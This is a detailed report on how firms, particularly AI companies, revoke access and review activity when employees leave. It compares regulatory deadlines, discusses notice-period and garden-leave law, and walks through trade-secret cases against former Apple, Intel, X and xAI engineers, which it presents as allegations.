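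In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, ranked "improper offboarding" first among the ten main risks of non-human identities. According to The Hacker News (2025), more than half of organisations have no formal process for offboarding these identities. Besides departing employees, OWASP's category covers credentials that remain after a company shuts down a service or drops a supplier.

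A firm can also put a single gateway in front of its most sensitive systems. If the training cluster accepts connections only through a gateway that checks the central account, a forgotten SSH key alone won't let a former employee in. This works well for servers the firm runs itself, but less well for cloud services that anyone can reach over the public internet.

### Deadlines on paper and delays in practice

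The automation enhancement is part of SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control on departures is PS-4. According to Open Security Architecture's *PS-04 Personnel Termination*, an organisation must disable system access within a period it chooses, revoke the person's credentials, hold an exit interview, recover equipment such as hardware tokens and building passes, and retain access to the information the person controlled.

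PS-4 leaves the deadline blank, so organisations that follow it can set very different ones. FedRAMP, the American government's approval scheme for cloud services, sets it at four hours in its baseline for low-risk systems, according to Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. The Defense Department's cloud rules set it at one hour, according to myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi allows 72 hours after an employee's last day, unless a supervisor or human resources directs otherwise, according to TAMU-CC's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*.

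CIP-004 is a mandatory rule for the North American power grid. As worded in myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 5.1*, it requires a utility to remove a person's unescorted site access and remote access within 24 hours of a termination. A separate part, myctrl.tools' *CIP-004-7 6.3*, covers stored information about the systems that run the grid.

| Rule | What must end | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, PS-4 | System access | The organisation chooses |
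| Defense Department cloud rules | System access | 1 hour |
| FedRAMP, low-risk baseline | System access | 4 hours |
| CIP-004-7, part 5.1 | Unescorted physical access and interactive remote access | 24 hours |
| CIP-004-7, part 6.3 | Use of access to stored system information | End of the next calendar day |
| Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi | System access | 72 hours after the last day |

All of these deadlines start when employment ends, so an employee who gives two weeks' notice can keep full access for those two weeks without the employer missing any of them.

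PS-4 has another gap. Its deadline applies to disabling system access, but the next clause, on revoking credentials, has no time limit. A cloud provider could disable the central account within the hour, leave an API key active until the next month, and argue that it had met the deadline. An auditor might well respond that a working key is system access.

The grid rule is more explicit that removing the "ability for access" may differ from deleting or revoking all of a person's rights. A utility can take back the badge and close the remote connection within 24 hours, so that any remaining passwords can't be used, and clean up the individual accounts later. This is the same idea as the gateway, and it suits a power station better than an AI firm whose engineers use dozens of internet services. NERC's *CIP-004-8 Technical Rationale* (2024), from the body that writes the grid rules, explains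 that the 24-hour limit on physical access does not cover some remote sites without a network connection, where changing a lock may require a visit.

Good data on how long revocation takes in practice seem to be scarce. ReliabilityFirst's mention of "many noncompliances" suggests that even a 24-hour deadline with legal penalties is hard to meet, but the phrase doesn't give a rate. The closest thing to a measurement comes from GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for passwords and keys. It found that 64% of secrets exposed as far back as 2022 still worked in early 2026, according to Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them*, a vendor's article.

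These secrets had leaked onto the public internet, so their owners had a more urgent reason to replace them than an employer has when an engineer leaves with a key in a private script. But many of the owners may not have known about the leak, and some of the keys may belong to hobby projects that nobody maintains. The figure doesn't cover central accounts, which employers probably close much faster. It does suggest that a key nobody is responsible for can stay valid for years.

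Even a one-hour deadline can be too slow after a dismissal. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers who had worked for a contractor that hosted data for federal agencies. Prosecutors alleged that the contractor fired both on February 18, 2025. Sohaib's access no longer worked when he tried to connect minutes later, but the contractor had left Muneeb's account active. Muneeb allegedly used it to delete about 96 databases of government information in roughly an hour. The alleged harm was mostly sabotage, but someone with the same access could have spent that hour copying files.

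The guidance on the university's PS-4 page says that organisations sometimes consider disabling a person's accounts before telling them of the dismissal. This is possible only when the employer decides the timing, because an employee who resigns knows about the departure before the employer does.

### Chang Liu and Apple's network storage

Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed against OpenAI on July 10, alleges in detail that an employee had access after leaving. What follows is Apple's account except where the text cites another source. The suit is pending, and OpenAI denies having or wanting any of Apple's trade secrets.

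Chang Liu worked at Apple for eight years as a senior system electrical engineer on the iPhone. He resigned on Thursday, January 22, 2026, and said he would start at OpenAI the following Tuesday, according to Apple's later request for an injunction, quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple’s Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). That Thursday was also his last day. Apple tried to schedule an exit interview to get his signature on a confidentiality reminder and confirm that he had returned his devices, but he did not respond.

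He had kept at least one Apple laptop that he had used to sign in to Apple's network. Within hours of leaving, he allegedly told Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, a colleague still at Apple, "I still have another computer". Apple says he planned to use it to reach confidential information that the two would discuss that evening. Within weeks he also used Peng's work computer, which was connected to Apple's network.

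On or around February 9, 18 days after he left, Liu got into Apple's network storage, a third-party cloud service that holds engineering files and project documents. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he wrote to Peng, who replied, "I'm ready."

Apple blames a "rare, previously unknown authentication bug". It says Liu downloaded dozens of confidential files over the following weeks, while working on hardware for OpenAI. One was a compilation of technical material more than a thousand pages long, and another was a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards. He also sent Peng links to project folders and told her what to study before her own interview at OpenAI. She left Apple on April 16 and then joined OpenAI.

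In an August 31 filing, Apple added that Liu had downloaded a circuit schematic in March and used it in a simulation for his new work. Apple says it learned this because he had opened the schematic on a Mac mini that later synchronised with the unreturned MacBook, according to a news report quoted in *Apple's New Evidence in OpenAI Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026). OpenAI had handed over the MacBook by then.

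OpenAI says Liu opened the files to help his former team and that they are irrelevant to his job at OpenAI. Its lawyers say he opened them "on behalf of Apple employees, for Apple work purposes", according to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026). Liu says Apple staff kept contacting him for help with finding files and with technical questions, according to Qureshi's *OpenAI Hits Back at Apple, Slams Company’s “Sloppy” Exit Policies* (2026). OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes some of his messages with Apple employees as support.

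In its request for an injunction, Apple accepts that Liu helped to return Apple information from his personal iCloud account and answered former co-workers' questions about where things were. But it argues that this cannot explain repeated downloads of large technical files.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) also reports what each side's expert found on Liu's devices. Apple's expert concluded that he used a trade-secret file in March, while the defendants' expert found no evidence that he used one with any AI platform. Both could be right, since a circuit simulator is not an AI platform. In October the judge ordered OpenAI to produce some evidence early but did not decide what Liu had done.

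If Apple's dates are correct, the revocation delay was at least 38 days, from January 22 to March 1. The full length is unknown. Apple did not answer TechCrunch's questions about how the bug worked or when the company revoked Liu's credentials, according to *Apple* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story.

Whether faster revocation would have helped depends on whether Apple had already revoked Liu's access. The complaint says that Apple disables access to network storage when an employee leaves. If it did so for Liu on January 22 and the bug let him in anyway, earlier revocation would have made no difference. But OpenAI says that Apple now blames "residual access", which SiliconANGLE (2026) explains as permissions left active by accident. If so, this was an ordinary offboarding failure, and revoking all of Liu's access on his last day would have prevented the downloads.

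| Alleged conduct | Would faster revocation of Liu's accounts have stopped it? | What else might have |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a laptop, with any files on it | No | Collecting it on the last day, or locking it remotely |
| Downloading files from network storage | Yes, if Apple had left permissions active; probably not, if a bug bypassed a disabled account | Testing whether access had really ended; an alert on any use by a former employee |
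| Using Peng's work computer | No | Requiring a fresh sign-in, with a fingerprint or hardware key, for sensitive folders |
| Receiving project updates from Peng | No | Closer monitoring of Peng's activity, though it would miss conversations |

Recovering the laptop might have prevented more than the first row suggests. Apple complains that Liu did not return the laptop "or delete the program that allowed the access", which suggests the bug depended on software he already had. If that software was on the laptop, locking the laptop on January 22 would also have ended his access to the storage. Apple had reason to act that day, because it knew he was joining a company with a hardware business and he was not answering messages about his devices. OpenAI blames Apple's practice of walking departing employees out immediately, which it says gives them almost no time to return equipment. That may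 explain a delay of a few days, but not why Liu still had the laptop months later.

Access testing means trying to get in after revocation as a former employee would, with an old device and an old session. It could have caught the bug, but Apple says few other users were affected, so tests on a handful of sample accounts might all have passed.

Comparing the storage logs daily with the list of current employees would have been more reliable. Apple evidently had usable logs, since it cites them as evidence that the other affected users do not appear to have taken anything. An alert based on those logs could have flagged Liu on February 9, before the alleged download of the schematic in March. Instead, Apple found the bug while investigating messages between Liu and Peng, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026).

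Peng was still an Apple employee with a legitimate need for the network, so nothing Apple did to Liu's accounts could have affected her access. Apple alleges that for months she kept Liu up to date on active projects, suppliers and engineering details.

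## Restricting access during the notice period

An employee who gives two weeks' notice normally spends that time handing over work, which involves opening old files, copying them and sending them to whoever takes over. Stealing files involves much the same actions, so the employer has to decide how much access a departing employee still needs before it knows whether they are handing over files or stealing them.

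### From closer monitoring to garden leave

| Option | What it stops | Cost in handover and goodwill | What the employer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work under closer monitoring | Nothing directly, though an alert may lead someone to step in | Almost none, unless the employee resents it | What theft looks like in the logs, soon enough to act |
| Reduced access | Copying from the systems the employer closes and by the routes it blocks | Some delay and perhaps some offence | What the person can reach, and what the handover needs |
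| Walk-out with pay | New copying through work accounts, devices and offices | Most of the handover, and colleagues see someone escorted to the door | That the person is leaving, and every credential and device they hold |
| Garden leave | The same copying, and early use at a rival of what the person knows | Most of the handover, months of salary, and often resentment | The same, and that the contract and local law allow it |

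Monitoring costs little, but someone has to distinguish theft from handover. An honest handover can look alarming, as messages that OpenAI published in August 2026 show. On his last day at Apple, Chang Liu, the engineer who allegedly downloaded Apple files after leaving, and a colleague were trying to transfer a large set of his work files, starting with a 64-gigabyte drive because it was "better than nothing". This would presumably have triggered an alert for bulk copying to a removable drive.

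The next morning the colleague was still transferring files, and wrote that they planned to finish before clicking "the sad button in workday". Workday is a widely used personnel system. If that button recorded the departure, and the record triggered revocation of access, the handover delayed revocation by most of a day.

Reduced access is often the best compromise for an AI firm. An engineer can explain a training run to a successor without being able to download the model, so the firm can leave email and project notes available while removing access to model weights, code repositories and chip designs. It can also block uploads to personal accounts. Restricting access this way requires a reliable list of what the employee can reach, which many firms don't have.

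An employer that removes someone on the day they resign still needs a handover. Chang Liu left Apple on the day he resigned, and his former colleague was still texting him technical questions in February and March, when he worked for OpenAI. On March 5, someone on the message thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be taken off. An employer can avoid some of this contact by paying the departing employee to answer questions by phone for two weeks, while the successor opens the files.

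Garden leave is the only option here that addresses what a person remembers, because it gives the knowledge time to become outdated. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continues, the field becomes about 1.7 times more efficient during six months of garden leave and 2.8 times more efficient during a year. By then, rivals will have found some of what the researcher knows, and some of it will be obsolete. If progress is faster now, a shorter leave would have the same effect.

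### Apple's rule and Di Liu

Apple's handling of the notice period depends on where the employee is going. According to Apple's (2025) complaint against Di Liu, a former engineer, someone who leaves to work on another company's product loses access immediately, while others can stay for a standard two weeks. Di Liu and Chang Liu are different people, and their cases are separate.

Di Liu joined Apple in 2017 and became a senior product design engineer on the Vision Pro, Apple's headset. Apple alleges the following sequence:

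- **October 18, 2024.** Snap, which owns Snapchat and also makes augmented-reality glasses, offered him a job.
- **October 30.** He resigned, telling Apple that he wanted to spend more time with his family and look after his health. He did not mention Snap, so he kept his access.
- **The next two weeks.** He repeatedly visited an internal web page that reminds departing employees to return confidential information.
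- **November 12.** He copied more than a dozen folders, containing thousands of files, to a folder called "Personal" in his own cloud storage account. They covered product design, unreleased technology, costs and suppliers.
- **November 15.** He left. (Apple also gives the date as November 14.)

Apple says a review of his work laptop showed that he had picked the folders one by one, renamed and reorganised some of them, and deleted files from the laptop to hide what he had done. He then took a product design job at Snap.

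Apple sued him only for breach of contract, in a California state court on June 24, 2025, seven months after he left. It did not bring a trade-secret claim or sue Snap. Apple bases its suggestion that he intends to use the files at Snap on the similarity of the two jobs. The complaint is one side's account, and he may well have wanted both more time with his family and a job at Snap.

Apple says it would have ended Di Liu's access at once if he had told the truth. That would have prevented the copying on November 12, as long as revocation worked. But the rule depended on a fact that only Liu could supply, and an employee who intends to take files has the most reason to withhold it. Liu also had full access for the 12 days between the offer and his resignation, so he could have copied the same folders then if he had expected to lose access on resigning.

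A narrower restriction might have been more effective. Apple's policy forbids staff to keep confidential material in their cloud storage "outside of the Apple Work folder", which suggests that work and personal folders can be in the same account. Software that blocks uploads to unfamiliar websites might miss files moved between those folders. But thousands of files named after secret projects appearing in an employee's personal folder two weeks after they resigned is a fairly specific warning sign. The laptop recorded enough for Apple to reconstruct the copying, so an alert during the notice period was probably feasible.

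### The "dreaded walk out"

In its 2026 suit against OpenAI, Apple alleges that recruits were learning to deliberately get around the rule. The central figure is Tang Yew Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who spent 24 years at Apple and rose to vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch.

Apple says that Tan kept or obtained an internal document, marked "Need to Know", on how Apple's managers should handle departures. It describes the security and forensic checks that Apple runs on departing employees. Tan and his OpenAI colleagues allegedly gave it to recruits who had not yet resigned, and OpenAI staff called it "a checklist that Tang put together".

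Apple also alleges that OpenAI advised recruits not to name their next employer and told them how to avoid the "dreaded walk out", so that they could stay for the usual two weeks. Recruits were allegedly told that they "won't sign anything at the exit interview" and should tell OpenAI "asap" if Apple asked them to sign something. Apple says people leaving for OpenAI have recently ignored its security staff and failed to give two weeks' notice.

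OpenAI says Tan kept the document to help new hires comply with Apple's security procedures, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI's bid to dismiss lawsuit*. In its August post, OpenAI also says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information, but it does not address the alleged advice about walk-outs. The suit is pending. In October, the judge approved a forensic inspection that the parties had agreed on, without ruling on whether anyone took secrets, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). Apple has since expanded its list of alleged trade secrets from 104 to 481, according to Qureshi's *Apple Claims OpenAI Took 481 Trade Secrets in Amended Lawsuit* (2026).

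Some of the alleged advice is ordinary. Lawyers often tell departing employees not to sign new documents, and the Sedona Conference accepts that employees may have good reasons not to disclose details of a new job. An employee can also dread being escorted out because it is humiliating, or because staying two more weeks would bring more pay or another batch of shares.

The managers' document is harder to explain. Apple says it already gives departing employees a checklist and a web page of instructions, so recruits did not need a confidential document to learn how to comply. It might have helped an honest person clear out personal files early, but it would have helped a dishonest person more by showing what Apple would check.

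Apple's rule gives people joining a competitor some reason to hide where they are going or to resign without notice. Those who hide it and stay for two weeks keep their access for longer. Leaving immediately ends that access but gives the employer little time to interview them or collect their devices.

### What should trigger a walk-out

The problem with a rule like Apple's is that it penalises honesty. Suppose that working out the notice period is worth W to an employee who is joining a competitor. The employer discovers a false answer during that period with probability d, and discovery costs the employee a further L. Telling the truth gives up W. Lying is worth (1 − d)W − dL on average, so it pays whenever:

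L < W(1 − d)/d

If the employer catches one lie in 20, the loss from being caught (L) must be more than 19 times the gain from getting away with it (W) before lying leaves the employee worse off on average. Apple cites Di Liu's LinkedIn profile as its source for his job at Snap. People usually update these profiles after they leave, so the chance of catching a lie (d) may be very low. Many people would tell the truth anyway, but a rule that works only on them provides little security.

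Paying employees for the notice period after walking them out makes honest employees less likely to hide their plans. For an engineer on $300,000 a year, two weeks' salary is about $11,500, so an unpaid walk-out gives even an honest engineer a reason to keep quiet. If the employer pays, that engineer loses only the goodbyes and a tidy handover. Pay doesn't make a thief more candid, because being walked out still removes the chance to copy files.

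An employer could ask every departing employee to state in writing where they are going next, and escort out anyone who declines. Employees could still lie, but a false written statement would at least be useful evidence later.

Walking everyone out removes the incentive to lie, but the firm pays for work it doesn't get. If a firm loses 500 people a year, each earning $300,000, losing two weeks of work from each costs about $5.8 million. If 5% of them, or 25 people, take something serious, the curve that Moore and colleagues fitted to CERT's cases implies that about a quarter of the 25 would steal during their last two weeks. The rule would therefore interrupt about six thefts, at a cost of roughly $900,000 each. That is a small sum for protecting the weights of a leading model, but too much for protecting a price list.

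The real cost per theft prevented would probably be higher, because once employees know they lose access when they give notice, anyone who wants files will copy them first. If three of the six thieves did so, the cost would double.

A better trigger for walking someone out is what they can access. If only 50 of the 500 can open model weights, training code or chip designs, walking out those 50 costs about $580,000 a year, and the other 450 can hand over their work as usual. The employer already knows, or should know, who has this access, so the rule doesn't depend on what leavers say about their next job. It also treats a researcher who is retiring the same way as one joining a rival. This will sometimes seem absurd, but it means that being walked out doesn't imply any wrongdoing.

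Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that summarised Apple's allegations, recommends that employers end leavers' access promptly. This is sensible, but even if employers do it for every leaver, it won't prevent copying before notice. In a suit reported in Sherwood News' *Musk’s xAI sues former employee alleging theft of trade secrets*, xAI alleges that an engineer, Xuechen Li, copied confidential files from his work laptop on July 25, 2025, just before he left for a job at OpenAI. He finished selling shares back to xAI that day, having sold $7 million worth that month. If he had not yet resigned, no notice-period control would have applied to him, though a large sale of shares might be a reason to monitor an employee more closely. OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a related suit that xAI brought against it.

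A criminal case against an engineer named Gong, whose employer made infrared sensors that can detect missiles, shows how copying can span several stages of a departure. The Department of Justice says that he moved more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to three personal storage devices on 16 days between March 30 and April 25, 2023. He transferred more than 1,800 of them after accepting a new job, so he may have taken close to half before then. Walking him out when he gave notice could have stopped only the copying he did after that.

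### When the employer picks the date

In a dismissal or layoff, the employer knows about the departure first, so it can plan the handover, prepare to revoke access, and end that access the moment it delivers the news. The employee gains nothing by concealing a new job, because the employer's decision doesn't depend on it. Walk-outs are therefore easiest to use in dismissals, but employers do not always use them.

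On July 7, 2025, Intel told Jinfeng Luo, a software engineer there since 2014, that his job would end on July 31. Intel's lawsuit against him does not give a reason, but the company was cutting thousands of jobs at the time, according to Security Boulevard's *Intel Sues Ex-Employee It Claims Stole 18,000 Company Files* (2025). Intel alleges that he tried to copy a file from his work laptop to an external hard drive on July 23, and that its security software blocked him. Five days later, he allegedly connected a network-attached storage device (a small file server) and downloaded almost 18,000 files over four days, including some that Intel had marked "Top Secret".

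By this account, Luo had full or nearly full access for all 24 days between notice and departure. Cutting it off on July 7, or even on July 23, would have prevented all of the alleged copying, and by July 23 Intel had the blocked file as a warning. One blocked file is weak evidence, since the employee may have been saving family photographs. But Intel would have lost very little by suspending Luo's access while someone asked him about it, because he had only eight days left in a job that Intel was ending.

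The blocked attempt also shows how reduced access can fail. A laptop treats an external hard drive as removable storage and a network device as another computer, so a rule that blocks the drive may not block the network device. Intel has not explained why one transfer failed and the other succeeded, but a firm that relies on blocking has to cover every route, because an employee can take data through any route left open.

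Intel says it noticed the transfer, opened an investigation and then tried to reach Luo more than a dozen times over three months without an answer. It sued on October 31, asking for $250,000 and the return of its files. According to Law360's *Intel Corporation v. Luo*, Luo asked the court in March 2026 to dismiss the case, saying that nobody had properly notified him and that he responded promptly once he found out.

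Employers sometimes keep laid-off staff on for weeks because they have to give notice. The WARN Act, a US federal law, generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. It does not require them to keep anyone's accounts open, so an employer can pay people for the 60 days and remove their access on the first day.

X Corp., the owner of the social network X, allegedly had a simpler failure, in which a fired engineer copied its source code. In 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it fired Yao Yue, who led work on making its infrastructure more efficient. She had posted "Don't resign, let him fire you", according to *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (Spoto, 2025). X alleges that after the dismissal she took a service elevator into its San Francisco office, supposedly to collect her belongings, and copied 6 million lines of source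 code from her company laptop to a USB drive (Meeker, 2025, *X Sues Over Open Source “Exfiltration”*). X says she launched a company, IOP Systems, days later.

Disabling Yue's accounts within a minute might have made no difference, because code already on a laptop can be copied without an account on the company's network. Taking the laptop in the meeting where she lost her job would have prevented the copying as X describes it. Cancelling her badge would have helped only if somebody had also been watching the service elevator. Meeker, a technology licensing lawyer, guesses that the usual security around departures was in chaos during the takeover, and X says Yue took advantage of the upheaval.

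X did not notice for almost two years. According to Expert Institute's *X Corp Accuses Former Engineer of Massive Code Theft*, a former supervisor told the company in October 2024 that Yue had talked openly about taking code, and a forensic review then found a large download. X sued on December 4, 2025.

The claims are unproven, and X and Yue were already in dispute over her dismissal. Platformer's *How one former Twitter employee could beat Elon Musk in court* reports that the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, accused X of firing Yue illegally for pushing back on its return-to-office policy. A judge at the agency rejected that case in 2024 because Yue was a supervisor, and the law does not protect supervisors. A reader of Meeker's blog questioned how a dismissed engineer could have slipped into the office unnoticed. Meeker also found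 no sign that X had asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove the related code that was public there.

X also claims that Yue expected to be fired, and her post suggests the same. Intel's layoffs were in the news for months. Employees can often anticipate a dismissal even if the employer chooses the day, and a worried engineer can copy files in advance just as someone planning to resign can.

### What the law allows

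Employers can lawfully end an employee's access almost everywhere, because employees have no general right to open their employer's files. Whether an employer can also keep that person away from a competitor depends heavily on location.

California, where many leading AI firms are based, is the hardest place to keep departing employees from joining a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for mild restraints. Since 2024, state law has also forbidden employers to enforce void noncompete clauses, regardless of where and when the employee signed them.

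In California, paid notice is mostly voluntary for the employee. A firm can forbid its employees to work for a competitor while it still employs them, so it can pay a departing researcher to stay at home for two weeks. But most private-sector employees in the state can resign at any time without notice, so the researcher can decline the money and join a rival immediately. A contract that required six months' notice and barred work for rivals in the meantime would look a lot like a non-compete, and relying on it would be a serious legal risk for the firm.

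UK law is much more favourable to garden leave. Senior employees there often have contractual notice periods of three or six months, during which they still owe loyalty to their employer. If the contract allows garden leave, a court can issue an injunction to stop the employee from joining a competitor early, but only for as long as the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest such as confidential information. Without such a clause, the employer may have to provide work. In *William Hill v Tucker* (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to let a bookmaker keep a senior dealer idle, because his specialised job required skills that needed practice and his contract gave the company no right to send him home.

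Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was keeping some British AI staff away from competitors for up to a year, at least partly on full pay. Six months was reportedly common for people working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Google said it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about how to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

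Florida has gone further than Britain with its CHOICE Act, which took effect in July 2025. The act covers people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county, which would include nearly any AI engineer. It lets an employer and employee agree on a notice period of up to four years, during which the employer keeps paying base salary and benefits. The employee can stop working after the first 90 days but needs the employer's permission to work for anyone else. The act also allows non-competes of up to four years, during which the employer need not pay anything. If the employee breaks the agreement, a court must normally issue an injunction.

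Four years is far longer than most AI secrets stay useful. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed to reach the same result would fall by a factor of 64 in that time. An AI firm also could not impose the restriction on its San Francisco staff by writing Florida law into their contracts, since California would treat it as void.

No nationwide rule settles these differences. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a ban on nearly all non-competes in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. That left the matter mainly to the states going into 2026. Minnesota, for instance, has banned new non-competes since 2023. In November 2025, the British government published a working paper on whether to cap non-competes, ban them outright or ban them below a certain salary.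 A ban on clauses that apply after employment ends would make garden leave more attractive to British employers, because employees on garden leave are still employed.

The case for letting people move freely between employers is strong. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston, because engineers carried know-how between firms. Hawaii provides more direct evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that after the state banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, these workers changed jobs about 11% more often and pay for new hires rose by about 4%. OpenAI, which benefits from this freedom when it recruits, argued in a filing that xAI's employees "have every right to go where they choose" (quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Trade-Secret Suit From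 xAI*, 2025).

Garden leave also applies to everyone who leaves for a rival, including the large majority who probably take nothing important. According to Apple, OpenAI employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and Apple has sued two of them. Six months of garden leave for all 400 would have kept skilled people idle for a combined 200 years.

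## Reviewing a leaver's activity, and the legal limits on doing so

An exit review has to find past copying while the employer might still get the files back. How well it works depends a lot on what the employer did months or years earlier.

### CERT's procedure

In their 2013 study, Moore and colleagues describe a review procedure that begins when the employee is hired:

1. **Consent.** The employee agrees, as a condition of the job, that the employer may review their activity and that it owns the material they work on.
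2. **Labelling.** "Data owners", the managers who decide who may use a given set of information, identify and label what is sensitive. The personnel department tracks who can reach it.
3. **Notice.** When one of those people resigns, or the employer plans to dismiss them, the personnel department tells IT or security staff.
4. **Search.** Those staff closely examine the person's access to sensitive material, back over the lookback window and forward to the last day.
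5. **Findings.** They report anything suspicious to the data owners, who help decide what to do.
6. **Plan.** The personnel department and the data owners agree on a response before the employee leaves.
7. **Confrontation.** They put the findings to the employee at the exit interview, and may then take legal action.

The fifth step exists because a security analyst can see that an engineer opened 200 documents but usually can't tell whether the engineer needed them, while the engineer's manager probably can. But the manager may be planning to leave for the same start-up. In some of CERT's cases, thieves recruited other insiders. For an AI firm's most sensitive material, somebody outside the team should therefore review the findings too.

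Moore and colleagues knew of no organisation that had tried the procedure, and they called it a hypothesis to test. They wanted to run trials inside organisations but expected difficulties, partly because theft is rare and extra scrutiny can lead to false accusations. They also reported that every theft they studied left technical traces that a reviewer could have examined. However, thefts that leave no trace seldom reach a court, so the study would probably have missed them.

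The last step also needs the employee to turn up, which Chang Liu allegedly did not do when he left Apple.

### Which logs to keep, and for how long

Moore and colleagues ask employers to keep activity logs for at least the length of the lookback window, so that staff can still review the activity of someone who resigns and leaves the same day. Their timing model supports a 60-day window, which requires at least 60 days of logs.

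That is a bare minimum, because it assumes the review starts on the day of departure. If the review starts later, the employer needs logs covering both the period under review and the delay. X heard about Yao Yue's alleged copying almost two years after it dismissed her, so reviewing her last 60 days of employment at that point would have required about two years of logs.

The useful records for an AI firm include:

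- searches, views and downloads in code repositories, document stores and the storage that holds model weights
- uploads, email attachments and wireless transfers to other devices
- connections of external drives, and printing
- badge swipes and camera footage
- questions put to the company's AI assistants, and the answers

Many camera systems overwrite their footage within weeks, so the employer should suspend automatic deletion of records of a person as soon as they give notice. Logs also have to identify individual people. If ten engineers run training jobs through one service account, the access log for the model weights will show only the account's name.

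Older logs are also worth keeping because they show what a person did in an ordinary week. Without that comparison, a reviewer who sees that someone downloaded 500 documents last week can't tell whether this is unusual.

### Apple's review of Xiaolang Zhang

A 2018 case at Apple is a good example of a review that worked. Xiaolang Zhang was a hardware engineer on the company's secret self-driving car project. An FBI agent, Proudfoot (2018), in *United States of America v. Xiaolang Zhang*, set out the following events in a sworn statement:

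- **April 30, 2018.** Back from four weeks of paternity leave, Zhang told his supervisor that he was resigning to move to China and be near his sick mother. Later in the meeting he said he would be joining XMotors, a Chinese electric car start-up. The supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in product security. Zhang handed over two iPhones and a MacBook, and Apple disabled his access immediately.
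- **May 1.** Apple's database team began to review his network history. A security lawyer started on his building access and asked for forensic analysis of his devices.
- **May 2.** At a second interview, Zhang denied having come to the campus during his leave. Apple's staff told him they knew he had been there on the evening of April 28. He then admitted it, and admitted taking data and hardware. Within an hour he had fetched his wife's laptop, a Linux server and two circuit boards.

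The logs made it hard for Zhang to deny what he had done. He generated 3,390 rows of activity in one confidential database on April 28 and 29, or about 1,700 a day. In the nine months from July 2017 to March 2018, he had generated 1,484, an average of five or six a day. Cameras also recorded him leaving the building with a large box on the night of Saturday, April 28.

Revoking Zhang's access the moment he resigned could not have prevented this, because he had already done most of the downloading. A three-day lookback window was enough to find it. Apple had his laptop within two days of his resignation. The laptop contained a folder of about 40 gigabytes, and Apple's forensic team considered roughly 60% of the data on it "highly problematic".

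Apple was also lucky that Zhang agreed to let its staff search and keep a laptop the company didn't own. If he had refused, Apple would have known that its files had been taken but had no quick way to recover them. Even with his cooperation, Apple had only his word that he had not sent the files anywhere else. He said he had taken the hardware because it might help him in a different job at Apple, and the data because he wanted to study it.

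The FBI searched the former Apple engineer's home in June and arrested him on July 7 at San Jose airport, after he had passed through security for a flight to China. The charge concerned a single 25-page document with circuit-board schematics, according to the Justice Department's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018). Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024) reports that he pleaded guilty in August 2022 and was sentenced to 120 days in prison.

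Apple investigated further because a supervisor was suspicious and Zhang was honest about XMotors. If he had given only his mother as the reason for leaving, Apple would have had the same logs but might not have read them in time. Reviewing the activity of everyone with access to the project's databases, about 2,700 people, when they leave would avoid relying on a supervisor's instinct.

### Devices, interviews and signed declarations

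Each kind of evidence in an exit review has its own gaps.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | What a person opened or downloaded, and when | Why, or what happened to the file afterwards |
| Image of a work laptop | Files, connected drives, transfers and signs of deletion | What is on personal devices and accounts |
| Badge records and cameras | Where a person was, and perhaps what they carried | What was in the box |
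| Interview | An explanation to compare with the logs, and sometimes an admission | Anything the person conceals and the logs don't contradict |
| Signed declaration | That the person knew the rules and gave a particular answer | Whether the answer is true |

Imaging means making a complete copy of a device's storage, which investigators can search without changing the original. It has to happen before the IT department wipes the laptop for the next employee. The contents of deleted files are often gone on modern encrypted drives, but an image may still show a file's name or that someone deleted it.

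A signed declaration helps mainly with honest or careless people, because it gives them a reason to check the personal cloud folder they had forgotten about. For others, it mostly creates a document that the employer can use later. In *X.AI Corp. v. Xuechen Li* (2025), xAI sued an engineer who allegedly copied files before leaving for OpenAI, and its first claim includes breach of a "termination certificate".

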